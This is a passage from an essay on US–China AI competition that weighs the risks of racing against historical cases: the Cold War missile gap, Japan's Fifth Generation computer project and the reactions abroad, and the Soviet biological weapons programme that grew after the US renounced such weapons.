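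Whether preparing is prudent depends on how much it provokes the rival. Suppose a Chinese race would do America 100 units of harm if it were unprepared and 40 if it were prepared, mostly because of accidents, and that preparing itself does 2 units of harm. If the chance of such a race is 10 per cent, the expected harm is 10 units without preparation and 6 with it (2 plus a tenth of 40), so America should prepare. But if preparing raised the chance to 30 per cent, the expected harm would be 14 units (2 plus 30 per cent of 40), and America would do better not to prepare. In this example, preparing is worthwhile as long as it keeps the chance of a race below 20 per cent.

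The numbers are invented, but they help sort the policies that people defend as preparation. Protecting model weights from spies, testing Chinese models and keeping some computing power in reserve would alarm Beijing very little. Cutting China off from chips while announcing a race for global dominance alarms it much more. Blocking state safety laws is hard to defend as preparation. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the contest is real. He finds that deregulation would still help only if leads lasted, safety rules seriously slowed companies, and the extra speed made the country safer overall. He rejects all three assumptions. The first looks weakest, given how quickly Chinese companies followed OpenAI into reasoning models.

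A cautious government could also watch for signs that China's aims had changed. Beijing might take chips away from commercial companies and concentrate them in one project, stop its companies from publishing their best models, or suddenly start buying every Nvidia chip it was offered. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, and a small secret project might show none of them. But these signs would be much better evidence of a race to superintelligence than another high benchmark score from DeepSeek.

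## The missile gap, 1957–1961

The missile gap was the belief, common in the United States between 1957 and 1961, that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). These rockets could carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other, and neither side could stop one after launch. Early in 1960, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 of them on launchers by the middle of 1961, but it had only four. The US government has declassified its missile estimates, which show how the belief formed, who doubted it, and what happened to policy after satellites disproved it. Nobody can yet check American beliefs about China's AI programme against Chinese archives.

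### From Sputnik to 500 missiles

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to David (2020), American intelligence missed both, as it missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the time.

A month later a panel led by H. Rowan Gaither reported to President Eisenhower. It had begun with a question about civil defence shelters but concentrated on whether American bombers would survive a surprise attack. Ruhr University Bochum's text of the *Gaither Report* (1957) warns that by 1959 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the nuclear bombers, might be "almost completely vulnerable" to Soviet ICBMs. The panel thought the Soviets might have 100 ICBMs by late 1959, according to the State Department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting*. The first Soviet ICBM did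 not go on duty until January 1960.

The intelligence agencies were just as alarmed. In December 1957, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* predicted that the Soviet Union would have ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 one year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first ten. According to a footnote, 500 was an arbitrary definition of a "substantial" force.

Fred Kaplan's history of the episode, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, traces the number to an earlier scare about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers, though the same planes may have flown past twice. Air Force analysts assumed that this was about half the fleet. They worked out the Bison factory's floor space from captured German photographs, assumed that it ran two shifts and gained efficiency as American factories did, and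 added a second factory that did not yet exist. From this they projected that the Soviets would have about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American planners had separately calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 to destroy their presumed targets, so the two figures seemed to confirm each other.

CIA economists found the mistake by reading the numbers on the bombers' tails. These ended in 10 to 14, then 20 to 24, then 30 to 34, with none in between, so the factory was making bombers in batches of five, not ten. The Air Force disputed this, and they were still deadlocked when the Soviets launched Sputnik. The agencies then dropped the high bomber forecasts but still believed that Moscow wanted a large nuclear force aimed at America. Kaplan writes that Air Force Intelligence essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. From 1958 it cited the floor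 space of missile factories to support that figure, but factory capacity only limits how much a country can build and is not evidence of how much it has decided to build.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, seemed to supply that evidence himself. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. Four months later a CIA paper accepted this as fact, according to the agency's internal history, *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). Khrushchev bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number was not so important and that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power". The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* quotes this reply as an example of enemies' incentive to overstate their strength, an obvious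 bias that analysts often overlook. Germany had never encouraged the Allies to fear its bomb in this way.

### The estimates and the real numbers

The table gives the main forecast in each National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint assessment for the president. Where the agencies could not agree, the table gives the CIA director's figure. The first two rows count missiles at completed sites, and the others count launchers with a missile ready.

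| Date of estimate | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 100 or more | – | 500 | – |
| August 1958 | – | – | 500 during the year | – |
| February 1960 | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 | – | 150 | – | 400 |
| June 1961 | – | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | – | 10–25 (September) | – | 75–125 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

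The actual numbers come from Parkinson and Potter. The Arms Control Association counts only two Soviet ICBMs at the end of 1960, but the difference is small compared with the forecasts. The United States had its first working ICBM in September 1959 and never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

The estimates fell in early 1960 partly because they now described what the Soviets would probably build, as Defence Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that January, and no longer what they could build. Soviet missile tests supported the change. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more test launches between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August there had been only 15, which suggested an orderly programme rather than a crash one. The administration's critics, however, suspected that it had changed its method to get a comfortable answer. Only a year before,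 Gates's predecessor had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as America. Senator Lyndon Johnson called in the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, and demanded to know why he had changed the "yardstick".

The new numbers were still almost entirely inferred. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the February estimate in the State Department's documentary series, was based partly on the number of missiles the Soviets would need to cripple SAC's bases. The August estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, says that the agencies could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range. By then a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected sites. It confirmed the test range, judged four others possible, and found none of the others probable. Roland Inlow, one of the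 CIA's leading missile analysts, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of construction on that scale.

### How each agency's figure matched its interests

In August 1960 the Air Force expected 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, Dulles expected 400, and the Army and Navy expected 200, although they all had largely the same evidence.

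The figures rank as one would expect from the competition for defence money. The Air Force could use a large Soviet missile force to argue for more bombers and missiles, since it would have more targets to hit and more losses to allow for. The Army and Navy competed with it for funding. Private companies also had a stake. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force officer who worked for Convair, the maker of America's Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing many Soviet tests. Symington repeated the claim to Dulles and then to Eisenhower. An intelligence committee investigated and found only the six ICBM tests already known. Lanphier's sources had probably counted tests of shorter-range missiles as well.

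Self-interest does not fully explain the overestimates. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its August 1960 estimate for the following summer was 37 times too high. The Army and Navy's estimate was 50, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), still more than 12 times too high. All of them assumed that the Soviets would deploy large numbers of the missile they kept testing.

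The services' stated reasons are more instructive than their budgets. The Army's intelligence chief argued in a footnote that the failure to find launch sites was itself evidence, and that dismissing it as insufficient "leads to unrealistic over-estimation". His Air Force counterpart was sure that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, so he reasoned that if the photographs showed no missiles, the cameras must have missed them. SAC's intelligence officers went further and claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, which meant that no photograph could have changed their minds.

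Analysts outside the government could not see this quarrel. After 1958 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, no longer received the national estimates and got its figures from the Air Force instead. Its strategists thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with 150 or 250 missiles, because they did not know that some agencies were forecasting 50.

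### What the cameras could and could not show

The U-2 spy plane flew at about 80,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet fighters. In August 1957 it found and photographed the ICBM test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Every flight violated Soviet airspace, and Eisenhower, who also hoped for an arms agreement, stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy. The planes made only 24 flights over a country more than twice the size of the United States. Their pictures could prove that a missile site existed, but anyone who believed in the gap could assume there were more missiles in the areas the planes had not photographed. The pictures therefore gave only a lower bound on the Soviet arsenal, just as tests of a Chinese company's published AI models give only a lower bound on what the company can do.

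On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights ended. That August a satellite in the secret Corona programme sent back its first film. It covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, though in much less detail. A second successful satellite photographed Plesetsk in December, and analysts identified two ICBM complexes in pictures from June and July 1961. The complexes closely resembled the launch areas at Tyuratam, so analysts now knew what to look for elsewhere.

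By September, satellites and other sources had given good coverage of only a little over half the regions where ICBMs were most likely. A rough calculation shows that this was enough to rule out a large Soviet force almost certainly, though a small one could still have been hidden in the uncovered regions. If the Soviets had 200 launchers, in 25 complexes of eight, and each complex had an even chance of lying in the covered part, analysts should have found about 12 complexes. They had found five confirmed or possible ones. The chance of finding so few would have been about one in 500, assuming that analysts recognised every site they photographed.

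In the spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had reported that the gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had practically no ICBMs. Data from the test range helped explain why, by showing that the Soviets were working on new missiles. Their first ICBM, the SS-6, was a good space rocket but a poor weapon, because its very cold fuel could not stay in the tanks for long and each launcher needed enormous support facilities. Around 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile. American analysts had mistaken the tests for preparations to deploy.

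In September the CIA's acting director told President Kennedy that the June figure of 50 to 100 was "probably too high" (Cabell (1961), *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*). On 21 September a new estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. The same document reported 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe. Khrushchev had been building missiles in large numbers, but most of them could not reach the United States.

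Better evidence improved the forecasts as well as the count. The September estimate projected 75 to 125 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

### The election

Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the charge that Eisenhower was letting the country fall behind. In a speech quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, he said America was losing the "satellite missile race" because of "complacent miscalculations" and "penny-pinching budget cutbacks". In October 1960 he told a television audience that the Soviets would be ahead in the early 1960s.

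Eisenhower did not believe in the missile gap. He had asked an aide to find out why the predicted Soviet bombers had never appeared, and the answer made him doubt the missile predictions too. But he would not tell Congress about the U-2, so he could not show his critics why he was calm. Day's *Of myths and missiles* flatly rejects the popular story that Kennedy learned the truth only after he became president. The Arms Control Association judges Kennedy a little less harshly, since the official estimates were still far too high in 1960, but it notes that he preferred the Air Force's numbers to what Eisenhower's officials told him in open and closed hearings. Kennedy won by about a fifth of a percentage point, a margin so small that the missile gap, or any of several other factors, may have decided the election.

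### Why the orders continued

Much of the American build-up began under President Eisenhower, who doubted that the missile gap existed. Bird and Bird write that after Sputnik the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. These came to include Polaris, a missile fired from submarines, and Minuteman, an ICBM kept in an underground silo.

Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no gap. In March Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and for double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen, though according to Gresham the Air Force had pressed for 10,000.

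One reason to continue building missiles was that those ordered in 1961 would face the Soviet force of 1965. US intelligence still judged in its September estimate that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practical, and that from about 1963 they could add 100 or even 150 a year. Penkovsky had also warned that the Soviets would eventually build the missiles, so it was reasonable for planners to expect a buildup.

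Another argument for new missiles did not depend on a gap. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror", an article published in January 1959, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depended on how many American weapons would survive a surprise attack, not on how the two sides' totals compared. Submarines and buried silos were the obvious way to protect the weapons, whatever the Soviet total. This argument supports building weapons that are hard to destroy, but it gives little support to any particular number of them. A few hundred such missiles would have been ample against the 91 Soviet launchers of 1963.

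Politics probably accounts for some of the rest. Kennedy had won office by promising to close the gap, so he could hardly announce that it had never existed and cancel the missiles. His government let the subject fade instead. In a conversation that Kennedy secretly recorded, McNamara called the gap a myth that had done "great harm".

### The Soviet response

In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that American nuclear forces were much stronger than the Soviet Union's. Khrushchev had bluffed to make a weak force look strong, and the United States had built more weapons in response. Now that everyone knew he was behind, he was worse off than if he had never boasted. This differs from a security dilemma, in which a state alarms its rival with real weapons, because Khrushchev had alarmed the United States mostly by claiming weapons he did not have.

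In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. Historians still debate how much he wanted to protect Cuba from invasion and how much he wanted to repair the missile balance. The second motive fits the Soviet arsenal, which had many missiles that could reach Florida from Cuba but very few that could reach it from Russia.

The Soviet ICBM force grew much as the pessimists had predicted, but later than they had expected. A later American estimate put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, and by 1972 it had 1,527, according to The Black Vault's copy of *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972). That was more than the United States had. The American build-up and the humiliation over Cuba surely gave Soviet leaders reasons to hurry. But the Soviets had begun developing their second-generation missiles by about 1958, before Kennedy ordered any build-up, so they would have built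 many anyway.

### Cause or pretext

McNamara came to think that the United States had built up its arsenal out of ignorance, and said in a 1967 speech that it would not have needed one so large if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Others generalized this into a theory that Americans always overestimate how many weapons the Soviets will build, plan for something even worse, and are already committed to the spending when the threat turns out to be smaller.

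Wohlstetter (1974) attacked that theory. He pointed out that the overestimates lasted about three years, and that the United States then underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would deploy for much longer. He added that American spending on strategic forces had fallen almost continuously from a high plateau between 1956 and 1961. Wohlstetter had a reputation to defend, since his own warnings had rested on the inflated estimates, but his point about the underestimates is still a good one. The point about spending proves less, because a country can spend less in total while buying more missiles if it also gives up expensive bombers. His dates are also a problem for McNamara, because the plateau began in 1956, the year before Sputnik, so fear of a missile gap cannot have created it.

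Kaplan suggests that the estimates served people who already knew what they wanted. The Air Force wanted a larger force, Democrats wanted a political issue, and most officials involved were certain of Soviet intentions before they had any evidence about Soviet missiles. When the claim of a bomber gap proved false, they replaced it with a claim of an equally large missile gap.

The autumn of 1961 is the best test of these views. By then, the official estimate of Soviet missile strength had fallen by more than four fifths in 14 months. If belief in a gap had been sustaining the American missile programme, the programme should then have shrunk, or at least stopped growing. There was still time to change it, because McNamara did not settle the final number of Minutemen until well afterwards. The difficulty of stopping factories and contracts can explain the missiles already on order, but not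 those he approved later. Belief in a gap explains the haste after Sputnik, when Washington paid for a dozen programmes at once because it did not know which would work in time. It is a much weaker explanation of why the United States went on to build 1,000 Minutemen.

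## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the reaction abroad, 1981–1993

In October 1981, two decades after the missile gap closed, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason, understand speech and translate languages. It called them the fifth generation, following those built with valves, transistors, integrated circuits and the densely packed chips of the time. The United States, Britain and the European Community soon had large computer research programmes of their own. *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) describes a global contest that lasted more than ten years. Japan published its plan and let foreigners work in the laboratory, whereas the Soviet Union had hidden its missile sites.

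### A bet on logic

MITI set up a research institute, ICOT, in 1982 under Kazuhiro Fuchi, who had conceived the project at a government laboratory. Japan's computer companies lent ICOT engineers for about three years at a time. The planners hoped the new machines would make small firms more productive, save energy and help care for an ageing population. They did not plan any commercial products.

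Fuchi built the project around logic programming, which French and British researchers had invented. In a logic program, the programmer supplies facts and rules, and the computer finds the steps that the programmer would have to list in an ordinary program. For example, a program might contain the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yuki's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If a user asks for Yuki's grandmother, the computer searches for facts that fit the rule and finds Aiko. Each use of a rule is one inference. A computer can often try many possible matches at once, so ICOT expected to gain speed by dividing the search among many processors. It aimed for at least 100 million inferences a second, when existing machines performed about 10,000.

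The project could fail if ordinary chips, which were improving quickly, overtook ICOT's special hardware before it was ready. It could also fail because even a very fast machine can only draw conclusions from the facts and rules that somebody has given it.

The project cost ¥54.15 billion over the decade and employed about 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). Ishikawa converts the cost to $417 million, at 130 yen to the dollar. At the 1983 rate of almost 240 yen to the dollar, it would have been about $230 million.

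### The alarm abroad

The most influential account of the project in English was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that use hundreds or thousands of rules to imitate a specialist's judgement. The book predicted that such programs would dominate computing by the 1990s and that America was in deep trouble unless it organised a systematic effort to compete. Feigenbaum told a committee of the House of Representatives that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable".

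He knew the Japanese researchers well, but he also had a stake in the American response. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for the Pentagon's riskier research, had long funded his work, and he recommended the agency to Congress as one of the organizations that could meet the challenge. He had also helped found two expert-systems companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which later won DARPA contracts.

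John McCarthy, who invented the AI programming language LISP, visited ICOT and came away much calmer. He reported in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that it had about 40 researchers, all under 35, which made it a tiny part of Japan's computer effort. McCarthy thought they would succeed in building parallel machines for logic programming, since that was straightforward engineering, but that the larger aims, such as giving computers common sense, needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he asked who at ICOT was working on common sense, he was told "no-one". He complained that Western computer scientists were using the project to spur on their colleagues and governments, in "apocalyptic language" suggesting that only one country's computer industry could survive.

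Common sense was McCarthy's own field, so he had reasons to think it important. But he raised his doubts in the same year the book came out, and they rested on facts that any visitor could check. Later visitors could see even more. According to the *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), one foreign specialist in parallel logic programming spent time at ICOT in February 1987 and returned that September for a year on an American government grant. The US Office of Naval Research also had a representative in Tokyo, David Kahaner, who wrote several reports on the project, including *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993).

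Alarm about the Fifth Generation project spread abroad because Japan had already taken the lead in cars and had overtaken the United States in memory chips within about a decade. A congressman who remembered the car industry could expect the same in computers without knowing anything about logic programming. The comparison was weaker than it looked, because Japanese companies had won in memory chips through superb manufacturing, whereas AI still lacked its basic ideas.

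### The Pentagon's billion dollars

The table lists the funding and dates of the main programmes. The ecu was the European Community's unit of account and the forerunner of the euro.

| Programme | Dates | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion ($417 million) |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983–1993 | $1 billion from the Pentagon |
| MCC, United States | From 1983 | $300 million in eight years from companies |
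| Alvey, Britain | 1984–1990 | £350 million, of which £200 million was public |
| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984–1988 (first phase) | 1.5 billion ecus, half of it public |

The American government's programme, Strategic Computing, is the best documented. DARPA commissioned a history of it and then withdrew its support, but the historians finished the book anyway. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) shows that Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted most of it before he had heard of the Fifth Generation. Kahn took over DARPA's computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. He thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were ready for rapid progress, and that the spending cuts of the 1970s had left good researchers short of money. By 1982 he had raised the budget to $82 million. He proposed a much larger effort to DARPA's new director, Robert Cooper,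 in the autumn of 1981, just as MITI was presenting its plan.

Kahn's drafts show how he and Cooper used Japan to argue for funding. In September 1982 Kahn asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years, citing competition with Japan, which he thought planned to outspend America five to one on general-purpose AI. In the draft of May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the rival, and the first phase was to cost $689 million. The final version, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with "certain critical problems in defense" and the chance to exploit recent technical advances. Its first phase was to cost about $600 million. The budget and the three fields of research stayed much the same when the main rival changed, as one would expect if Kahn had chosen the programme before he chose the threat.

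Kahn's five-to-one figure also looks wrong in hindsight. ICOT's spending averaged about ¥5 billion a year, or about $23 million at the 1983 exchange rate. Kahn's office alone was already spending more than three times as much, though its budget covered all kinds of computing and Japanese companies also had their own research programmes.

Cooper and Kahn went to Japan to judge the threat. They concluded that the Japanese were far behind in computers and AI and had taken the wrong path, but they used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper told the historians, and he said he had done so unabashedly in private talks with members of Congress. He said this years later, when the project's failure was becoming obvious, and may have remembered being more sceptical than he was. But McCarthy had reached similar conclusions in 1983, so the evidence was available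 to Cooper.

Other people did fear the Japanese project. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's computer science laboratory, recalled that he "got on the horn and started screaming" when he learned of it. Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, was also worried. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, scolded Cooper for seeming indifferent to Japan and recommended giving him much more than the $50 million he wanted for the first year. Congress approved the programme that December.

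Congress's belief that Japan was ahead probably did more to win DARPA the money than to decide how DARPA spent it. Kahn's budget was already rising and President Reagan was increasing military research, so some expansion would have come without MITI, but a separate programme on this scale would have been harder to sell. The programme's details came mostly from Kahn's scientific hopes and from Cooper's insistence on products that generals could understand. These products were a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help admirals plan battles, none of which responded to Japan's project on logic programming.

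Computer scientists were best placed to correct Congress, but they also stood to gain from its mistake. They mocked Feigenbaum as "chicken little", yet most welcomed the money. An American paper from the period, posted by the Nautilus Institute (2012), includes the remark that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress.

### Companies, Britain and Europe

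American companies organised too. Early in 1982, partly in response to Dertouzos, William Norris of Control Data called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), where researchers from competing firms would work together on software, computer design and chip packaging. It opened in September 1983 with 19 member companies.

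MCC was organised similarly to the Fifth Generation project, and people often described it as America's reply. But its founders had a better-established reason to worry, because Japanese chipmakers, working in consortia with their government, were already taking their markets. Forty American firms had founded another research cooperative, for semiconductors, in 1982. The Pentagon had started a programme to modernise military chips in 1979, two years before MITI's announcement. Because the worry about chips was justified, the more doubtful worry about AI seemed more credible.

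Antitrust law was a bigger obstacle to cooperation than money. American law let injured parties claim three times their losses from firms that colluded, and IBM and AT&T reportedly stayed out of MCC because the Justice Department had only recently stopped pursuing them. In 1984 Congress limited damages against joint research ventures to the actual losses. More than 173 consortia had registered by 1991. The change outlasted the belief in a Japanese lead and was one of its more durable results.

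The evidence that the Japanese plan prompted a foreign programme is strongest for Britain. Japan invited the British to take part, and in October 1981 the Department of Industry sent officials, academics and businessmen to the conference in Tokyo. The government then appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom, which recommended a national programme, and ministers approved it in 1983. But the Alvey Programme differed from ICOT. It spent much of its money on chips and software engineering, which British industry would have wanted help with whatever Japan did. It also gave new funding to AI researchers, whose support had shrunk after a damning official review in 1973.

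ESPRIT, the European Community's programme, owed less to the Fifth Generation. Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, had begun bringing together the heads of Europe's twelve largest electronics companies around 1980. The companies were losing ground to both American and Japanese firms, and Davignon wanted them to cooperate across borders. The Japanese plan added urgency, but the case for cooperation would have been good without it.

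### How the projects ended

In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the Fifth Generation project was "fizzling to a close", in a story reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The project had missed many of its goals, and Japan's computer industry did not want its technology, so the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. ICOT had built working parallel machines for logic programming, as McCarthy expected. But there was no sign of a computer with common sense, and the industry had meanwhile moved towards ordinary chips and standard software.

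The project trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. Philip Treleaven, a foreign computer scientist who evaluated it for ICOT, thought the most valuable part of the ten-year project was the plan itself, because making it had brought Japan's experts together and spread their conclusions through industry (*Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*).

DARPA's Strategic Computing program failed in much the same way as the Fifth Generation project. It did help make massively parallel computers practical, and by 1989 one of its speech systems could recognise a thousand-word vocabulary with 94 per cent accuracy. A planning program helped the army move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. But DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant before they were finished, and its researchers never found a general way to make expert systems reason.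 Roland and Shiman conclude that America's lead over Japan in AI grew during the decade. They give Strategic Computing only part of the credit, and note that some of its supporters thought the Japanese had taken the wrong approach from the start.

MCC's best-known AI project, Cyc, began in 1984 and tried to encode common-sense knowledge by hand, a problem nobody at ICOT was working on. It became a separate company without producing a general reasoner. Alvey got British firms and universities to work together but could not save the country's largest computer maker, ICL. Fujitsu bought 80 per cent of ICL in 1990.

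As the threat faded, governments changed their programmes, but seldom because of anything they had learned about Japan. A law meant to reduce the federal deficit cut Strategic Computing's funding in 1986 and 1987. DARPA then shifted its effort from machine intelligence to fast scientific computers, where it was having more success. Mrs Thatcher's government did not replace Alvey with a programme on the same scale, largely because it had turned against subsidising industrial research. The European Community, by contrast, roughly doubled its contribution to ESPRIT in 1988, to 1.6 billion ecus.

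American officials eventually stopped using competition as an argument. In January 1990 the agencies planning the new programme for fast computers agreed to avoid that argument, because President Bush's advisers disliked anything that sounded like government direction of industry. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, and Congress never asked what had happened to the plan to build thinking machines.

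By then, fear of Japan had shifted to high-definition television. DARPA's director, Craig Fields, lost his job in April 1990 after the agency funded an American company that was also talking to Japanese investors. Japan had spent two decades on its analogue system, but by 1992 some engineers believed digital television would soon make it obsolete.

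## The US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and the Soviet response

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons, which used germs to sicken people, livestock or crops, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. Two years later the Soviet leadership secretly approved a huge expansion of its own programme, and in April 1972 it signed a treaty banning such weapons. Americans had overestimated Soviet missiles and would later overestimate Japanese computers, but the Soviet biological weapons programme really was expanding, and Washington took almost two decades to learn its scale. This historical case supports the disarmament argument better than any other.

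### What Nixon gave up

The United States had been making biological weapons since the Second World War. It developed them at Fort Detrick in Maryland and produced them at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. Nixon ended the program except for defensive research, such as work on vaccines. In February 1970 he also gave up toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Otherwise the army could have kept growing the bacteria that cause botulism and called their toxin a chemical weapon. He kept the nuclear arsenal, as well as chemical weapons for retaliation.

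The decision, which Tucker examines in *A Farewell to Germs*, followed a six-month review by every relevant agency. The review found no compelling military advantage in biological weapons. Germs take days to make anyone ill, so they cannot stop an advancing army, and their spread depends on the wind. Nixon spoke of their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States did not need them as a deterrent either, because it had nuclear weapons. When his speechwriter William Safire asked about keeping a few as a deterrent, Nixon replied that if anyone used germs on America, "we'll nuke 'em".

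Nixon's advisers also worried that poorer countries might copy the American programme to get a "poor man's atomic bomb". A country with thousands of nuclear warheads gains little from a cheap way to kill large numbers of people, but its weaker enemies gain a lot. Secret American trials had already shown that germs could kill on a vast scale. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, therefore describes the renunciation as partly an attempt to mislead other governments into believing that the weapons were not worth having.

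In both payoff tables in the first section, a country that restrains itself while its rival races gets the worst result. Nixon's advisers did not see biological weapons that way. They preferred that Moscow give them up too, but if it did not, the United States still had its nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive notes that neither Nixon nor Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, mentioned the decision in his memoirs, which suggests that neither thought he had given up much. Few people in Washington think frontier AI is as dispensable.

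### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in July 1969. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped that demand in 1971. The two superpowers negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention between them. It bans countries from developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring the weapons. But according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the superpowers removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site checks.

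A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Washington could accept such a weak treaty because it was giving up the weapons anyway. Inspections would also have been difficult, since laboratories need dangerous germs and large fermenters for vaccines as well as weapons. Moscow ratified the treaty in 1975 and declared that it had no biological weapons.

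### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme began in 1928, decades before the treaty, when perhaps only France had anything similar. By the late 1960s it had stalled. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives two probable reasons. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary, and Soviet biology was still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose bogus theories Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed on the field. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, claimed that the military command considered closing it.

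Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist in his thirties who advised the Politburo, helped to rescue the Soviet biological weapons program. He wanted money to catch up with Western molecular biology. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee that the country needed molecular biology to develop biological weapons. He probably also warned officials that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new ones. Several former colleagues said that he had no personal interest in weapons. He is supposed to have said that nobody on the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the quotation may be apocryphal. Robert Kahn used a similar tactic a decade later, when he cited Japan to win money for computer research that he already wanted to do.

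Ovchinnikov's main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military programme and had to defend it against colleagues who thought it useless. The Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971, four months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria that resisted several antibiotics, and to alter germs so that vaccines would not work against them and medical tests would not detect them. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health had their own laboratories, and the whole programme grew to 40 to 50 sites. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the number of people involved at 65,000. At least seven factories were ready to make thousands of tons of germs within a year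 of an order.

Most employees were not supposed to know what the work was for. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, only 30 of 4,200 staff were cleared to know that the research was offensive, according to CISSM (2013), a University of Maryland research centre. The others heard that it was civilian or defensive, though Domaradskij thought only a very naive person would have believed that.

By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. But the engineered strains never reached the stockpile, which still consisted of germs that scientists had improved by older methods, much as they had in the 1960s.

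### How the programme came to light

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk killed 68 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After the story reached Western newspapers, American analysts went back to that spring's satellite pictures. According to the National Security Archive, they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19.

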